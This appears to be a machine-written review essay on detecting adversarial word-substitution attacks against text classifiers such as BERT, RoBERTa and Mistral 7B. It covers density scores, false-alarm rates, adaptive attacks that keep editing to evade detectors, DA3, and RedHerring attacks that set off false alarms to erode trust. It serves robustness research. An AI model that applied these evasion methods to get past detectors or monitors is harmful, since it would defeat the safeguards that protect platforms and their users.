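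A comparison with GradMask helps explain RTD-Guard's good results. GradMask masks the words that matter most to the classifier, which in an ordinary review are those that express the opinion. Masking them changes the classifier's confidence and causes a false alarm. RTD-Guard masks words that its discriminator finds out of place in their context. In ordinary texts these are often names or connecting words, which can usually be masked without much effect. Zhu and colleagues found that masking more words worsened GradMask's results but not RTD-Guard's.

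RTD-Guard nevertheless depends partly on how far an attack pushes a text past the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues assume that attacked texts lie just past it, so that masking a few words is enough to reverse the prediction. They didn't test attacks that push texts further, or any text written by a large language model. They also left out SST-2, the dataset on which RDE performed worst. Five tokens would be nearly a third of a typical SST-2 sentence, so masking them might sharply change the classifier's confidence even when the sentence hasn't been attacked.

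### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a site receives 100,000 reviews, of which 100 are attacks. With RDE's detection rate of 96.6% for TextFooler and a false positive rate of 10%, the results would be:

| | Reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 97 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 9,990 |

Only 97 of the 10,087 flagged reviews, about 1%, are attacks. RTD-Guard's higher detection rate of 98.5% would catch two more attacks but barely change that percentage, which depends mainly on the false positive rate.

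A company that discarded every flagged review would lose 9,990 genuine reviews to remove 97 planted ones. Mixed and lukewarm reviews would disappear more often than enthusiastic or hostile ones, because a density score tends to flag texts that fall between the labels. This could distort the company's picture of its customers more than the attacks would, since the attacks make up only 0.1% of the reviews.

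For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% without any loss of detection. The benchmark is too small to test whether RDE comes close to that. It uses at most 2,000 attacked IMDB reviews and a similar number of ordinary ones, so a 0.1% false positive rate would mean about two false alarms at most.

A detector is more useful when there is reason to suspect an attack. With the same detection and false positive rates, 71% of alarms are correct if a fifth of a product's reviews are attacks. A sudden rise in the share of flagged reviews could also reveal a campaign against a product, even if nobody can tell which flagged reviews are genuine.

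## Stopping at the decision boundary, and attackers who go further

Density scores find many attacked texts, but perhaps only because of where the attacks stop. The argument runs as follows:

1. The common attacks stop as soon as the label changes.
2. The altered text therefore lies just past the decision boundary.
3. Few ordinary texts lie near the boundary.
4. The altered text therefore looks like an outlier.

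If attacked texts are outliers only because attackers stop at the decision boundary, an attacker could escape detection by editing further, until the text looks typical of its new label. If they are outliers for some other reason, more editing won't help much.

### Testing the early-stopping argument

The attacks in the benchmark stop at the first change of label, and Yoo and colleagues say that all attack methods do this. Stopping there saves queries and keeps the number of edits low, and researchers count both in an attack's favour. But the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it. The original DeepWordBug makes every edit it is allowed, and GBDA aims for a point well beyond the boundary.

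It is less certain that the altered texts end up just past the boundary. An attacker can only swap whole words, and the last swap can move a text far past the boundary, as "spotless" did. The attacked texts that Chiang and Lee examined had confidences up to 1. How far a text overshoots probably depends on its length. Changing one word among 160 usually changes the probability a little, so the search should stop close to the boundary, but changing one word in a short sentence can change it a lot. This may partly explain why detectors do worse on SST-2 than on IMDB.

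In *DA3*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference when they attacked BERT with BERT-Attack. The classifier's confidence was above 0.9 for most original texts in both MRPC and SST-2. On MRPC, where it judges whether two news sentences mean the same thing, its confidence was below 0.6 for most altered texts. On SST-2, the altered sentences were less clearly separated from the originals.

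That last figure supports the claim that few ordinary texts lie near the boundary. But the claim depends on how well the classifier separates the labels, and many of the ordinary texts it misclassifies probably lie near the boundary. A comparison group that contains only correctly classified texts therefore makes the area look emptier than it is.

Even a text between two labels is an outlier only under a score that treats the labels separately. Wang and colleagues describe measuring the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean for all the training texts. They set the threshold at what they call a 99% false positive rate, presumably meaning that 99% of training texts pass. On SST-2 with BERT, this distance flagged only 3% of TextFooler's successes, while a confidence threshold set the same way flagged 44%, as calculated from their published success rates. This pattern follows from the early-stopping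 argument, because a point midway between two clusters is close to their common centre but gets low confidence from the classifier.

The argument can't account for any unusual features of attacked texts that the classifier labels with high confidence, since those texts aren't near the boundary. It also doesn't explain how Raina and Gales's detector found so many altered news items whose label had not changed. The gradient-guided attack A2T also behaved quite differently from the other attacks in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The distance score flagged 71% of its successes against BERT on SST-2, but only 2% against RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this gap. Since the two classifiers are similar, it may come from something peculiar to the BERT setup.

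### Continuing to 90% confidence

Yoo and colleagues tested the argument more directly. They assumed an adaptive attacker who knows that the detector relies on feature vectors but can't see the model's parameters. The attacker continues after the label changes, until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability above 0.9. They ran TextFooler and PWWS on IMDB in this way. The table gives each detector's AUC against the ordinary attack and the extended one. RDE is their density score.

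| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 0.977 → 0.947 | 0.986 → 0.929 | 0.952 → 0.924 | 0.972 → 0.920 |
| Direct Gaussian | 0.945 → 0.930 | 0.940 → 0.904 | 0.924 → 0.907 | 0.933 → 0.901 |
| FGWS (rare words) | 0.871 → 0.879 | 0.880 → 0.905 | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.936 → 0.953 |
| Perplexity | 0.769 → 0.790 | 0.784 → 0.844 | 0.717 → 0.737 | 0.761 → 0.817 |

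The extended attack swaps more words, which makes it easier to detect with methods based on the words themselves. Against PWWS on RoBERTa, the rare-word detector even overtook RDE. An attacker would therefore gain less from going further if the defender ran both. The extra edits also take more queries, with the average for TextFooler on RoBERTa rising from 625 to 786 per text.

RDE's AUC fell by only three to six percentage points when the attack no longer stopped early. This suggests that early stopping only partly explains why attacked texts are outliers, since one might expect a much larger drop if it were the only reason.

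I would be a mistake to rest much on this, though.

When an AUC is close to 1, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in errors. Under TextFooler, the chance that an attacked review looks less suspicious than an ordinary one rose from 2.3% to 5.3% for BERT, and from 1.4% to 7.1% for RoBERTa. An attack that continues to 90% confidence also still stops short of where most ordinary reviews lie, because the classifier's confidence in those is nearly always close to 1. In the invented two-dimensional classifier, continuing to 90% would move the text that stopped early from 0.2 to only about 0.37 on the horizontal axis, and the detector would keep flagging it until the classifier was about 99.6% confident.

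### A repair, and an attacker with full access

Yoo and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance by adjusting the classifier. They took 80 attacked texts that had stopped at the first change of label, and trained the classifier briefly to be as unsure as possible about them. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the label probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is largest when all labels are equally probable. The training therefore pushes attacked texts towards the decision boundary and away from the ordinary texts of either label. After five small updates, RDE's AUC against the extended TextFooler attack rose from 0.947 to 0.956 for BERT and from 0.929 to 0.945 for RoBERTa. Against PWWS, it rose from 0.924 to 0.942 and from 0.920 to 0.945. RoBERTa's accuracy on its original task hardly changed (95.1% before and 95.2% after).

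With this repair, RDE loses the advantage of needing no examples of attacks. The repair also makes the early-stopping argument true by design, because the defender has trained the classifier to put attacked texts where ordinary ones are rare. Yoo and colleagues don't mention running new attacks against the adjusted classifier, as a determined attacker would.

An attacker with full access to the model could target the density score itself, and Yoo and colleagues accept that such an attacker would easily evade RDE. They approximated this case by continuing the attack until the classifier completely misclassified the text. They report that the resulting texts evade RDE, but have more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. They conclude that people or other kinds of detector could find these texts. The better results for FGWS and perplexity against the milder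 attack make the claim about other detectors plausible, but they didn't test whether people could find the texts.

This result favours the early-stopping argument more than the 90% experiment does. If a text evades the density score once the classifier is fully confident in the wrong label, its earlier position between the labels must have contributed a lot to its detection. Yoo and colleagues give no AUC for the stronger attack, so it is hard to say how much. They also don't report how many texts could be pushed that far. An attacker who has to keep the meaning may run out of acceptable substitutes first, and the text then stays near the boundary whatever the stopping rule.

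### Attacks trained to look ordinary

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, DA3, to avoid the two signs that reveal attacked texts. They trained a language model to propose substitutes that leave the classifier confident in the wrong label and keep the text's representation close to the training data. DA3 still stops as soon as the label changes, so it tests whether choosing better words can make up for stopping early.

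The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on BERT that the confidence threshold flagged. In CoLA, the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. The figures for the three older attacks are calculated from the published success rates.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | DA3, no confidence training | DA3 |
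|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 44 | 42 | 30 | 52 | 30 |
| CoLA | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| RTE | 30 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 27 |
| MRPC | 40 | 38 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the training rewarded confidence. Rewarding confidence made a large difference on SST-2 but very little elsewhere. On SST-2, it lowered the attack's overall success rate from 98% to 77% but raised the share of texts that both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector from 47% to 54%. Training for a small Mahalanobis distance had similarly modest effects. The largest was on CoLA, where the share of texts that the distance score flagged fell from 6.8% to 3.4%.

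DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, was about as hard to detect as DA3 on SST-2 and CoLA, and harder on RTE and MRPC. An attack can therefore leave the classifier confident without special training.

The very low figures for CoLA probably have a simpler cause. In one of the paper's examples, DA3 changed "the less attention you should pay to him" to "the less noticed you should pay to him", and the classifier's label changed from acceptable to unacceptable. The new label is correct, because the new sentence is ungrammatical. Such texts are ordinary examples of their new label, so there is no reason for a detector to flag them as unusual. On SST-2 and MRPC, three judges checked 50 pairs of texts from each dataset. They gave the correct label to 68% of DA3's texts in both, compared with 74% of the originals in SST-2 and 76% in MRPC.

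Wang and colleagues also tested the texts they had made to attack BERT on Mistral 7B, a language model they prompted to classify. On SST-2, DA3's texts changed Mistral's answer in 34% of cases and TextFooler's in 26%, and the confidence threshold flagged none of these successes. This fits the early-stopping argument well, because the searches had stopped at BERT's decision boundary, which may not be near Mistral's. But if a prompted model is unsure about many ordinary texts, a threshold that lets 99% of them pass would be very lenient, which could also explain the result.

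### The warning from image research

In image classification, many detectors have failed against attackers who knew about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They tested each against an attacker unaware of the detector and one who knows everything about it. They also considered an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in use but not its parameters.

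Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their developers believed, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. Against attacks designed for each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector had caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Once the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties people had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples came from the particular attacks researchers had used.

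Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for doubt. Suppose a detector works perfectly for an input $x$ up to a distance $\epsilon$. This means that it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. One can then build a classifier that needs no option to reject, and that labels every altered version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ correctly:

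1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, use its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that it accepts, and use the label of $x'$.

The search always finds something, because the original $x$ is within range. Whatever it finds has the right label, because

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

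and the detector makes no mistakes within $\epsilon$ of $x$. For images, the search takes far too long to be practical. But nobody knows how to get a much more robust classifier by spending more computation, so a detector that implies one deserves suspicion. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known.

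The proof works for any measure of distance, so it also covers text if distance is the number of words changed. A detector that handles up to four changed words implies a classifier that handles up to two. The search is practical for short texts. A 16-word sentence with eight possible substitutes per word has only 7,809 versions with at most two changes, including the sentence itself. However, the substitutions must work in both directions, or the search may fail to get back to the original. Lists of nearest neighbours don't guarantee this, because one word can be on another's list without the other being on its own.

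Tramèr's theorem is compatible with the high AUCs of text detectors because it concerns the worst altered text within range, whereas those AUCs are averages over texts from attackers who were unaware of the detector. The theorem does imply that a detector robust to every permitted word swap would be about as great an achievement as a classifier robust to half as many swaps.

Carlini and Wagner's experiments carry over less completely to text. An image attacker can meet an extra requirement by adjusting thousands of pixels slightly, with little visible change. A text attacker has to change another word, which may alter the meaning or break the grammar. Yoo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since going further evaded the density score but damaged the text. However, both their experiments and those of Wang and colleagues used word-by-word attacks. A large language model that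 rewrites whole sentences has many more fluent options, so it may be able to evade detection with less damage to the text.

### RedHerring: setting off false alarms

An attacker can also target people's trust in the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes adding words to a text so that the detector reports an attack while the classifier still gives the correct label. A moderator who checks the alarm sees a correctly labelled post with nothing obviously wrong. After enough such alarms, moderators may ignore the detector, or the company may stop using it.

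Rusert tested three detectors, each with three classifiers per dataset. Two of them, WDR and FGWS, measure how the classifier's output changes when words are removed or replaced. The third, UAPAD, relies directly on the early-stopping argument. It disturbs the input slightly and flags it if the label changes, on the assumption that attacked texts lie close to the boundary. The table shows the percentage of texts flagged before and after RedHerring altered them, averaged over the classifiers. These percentages are calculated from the detectors' accuracies, because most of the figures the paper lists as false positive rates are increases in the rate.

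| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 13 → 39 | 17 → 65 | 13 → 58 |
| IMDB | 14 → 34 | 11 → 82 | 23 → 44 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34 → 88 | 16 → 86 | 25 → 74 |
| SST-2 | 37 → 92 | 26 → 85 | 33 → 74 |

The classifiers' accuracy rose slightly in most cases, because the attack rejects additions that would change a correct label. Training WDR on RedHerring's texts barely helped. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, WDR still flagged more than 80% of newly altered texts.

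Three people also judged 40 texts of each kind, and they could see the classifier's and detector's decisions. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts attacked with PWWS, and only 41% of texts attacked with RedHerring.

Whether these alarms are false depends on the detector's purpose. Someone did tamper with the texts, so a company that wants to discard manipulated reviews would be right to remove them. But the alarms waste the time of a moderation team that only needs correct labels. Rusert didn't test a density score such as RDE, so it remains unclear how easily an attacker could move a correctly labelled text into a sparse area of embedding space.

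Rusert proposes checking the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm, since ordinary attacks lower it and RedHerring doesn't need to. With a limit of about 0.9 on AG-News, the share of RedHerring's texts that FGWS handled correctly rose from 35% to 83%, while FGWS's detection of PWWS attacks fell from 97% to 89%. The check works only if attackers stop early. Yoo and colleagues' extended attack continues until the confidence is above 0.9, so the check would discard the alarms its texts set off.
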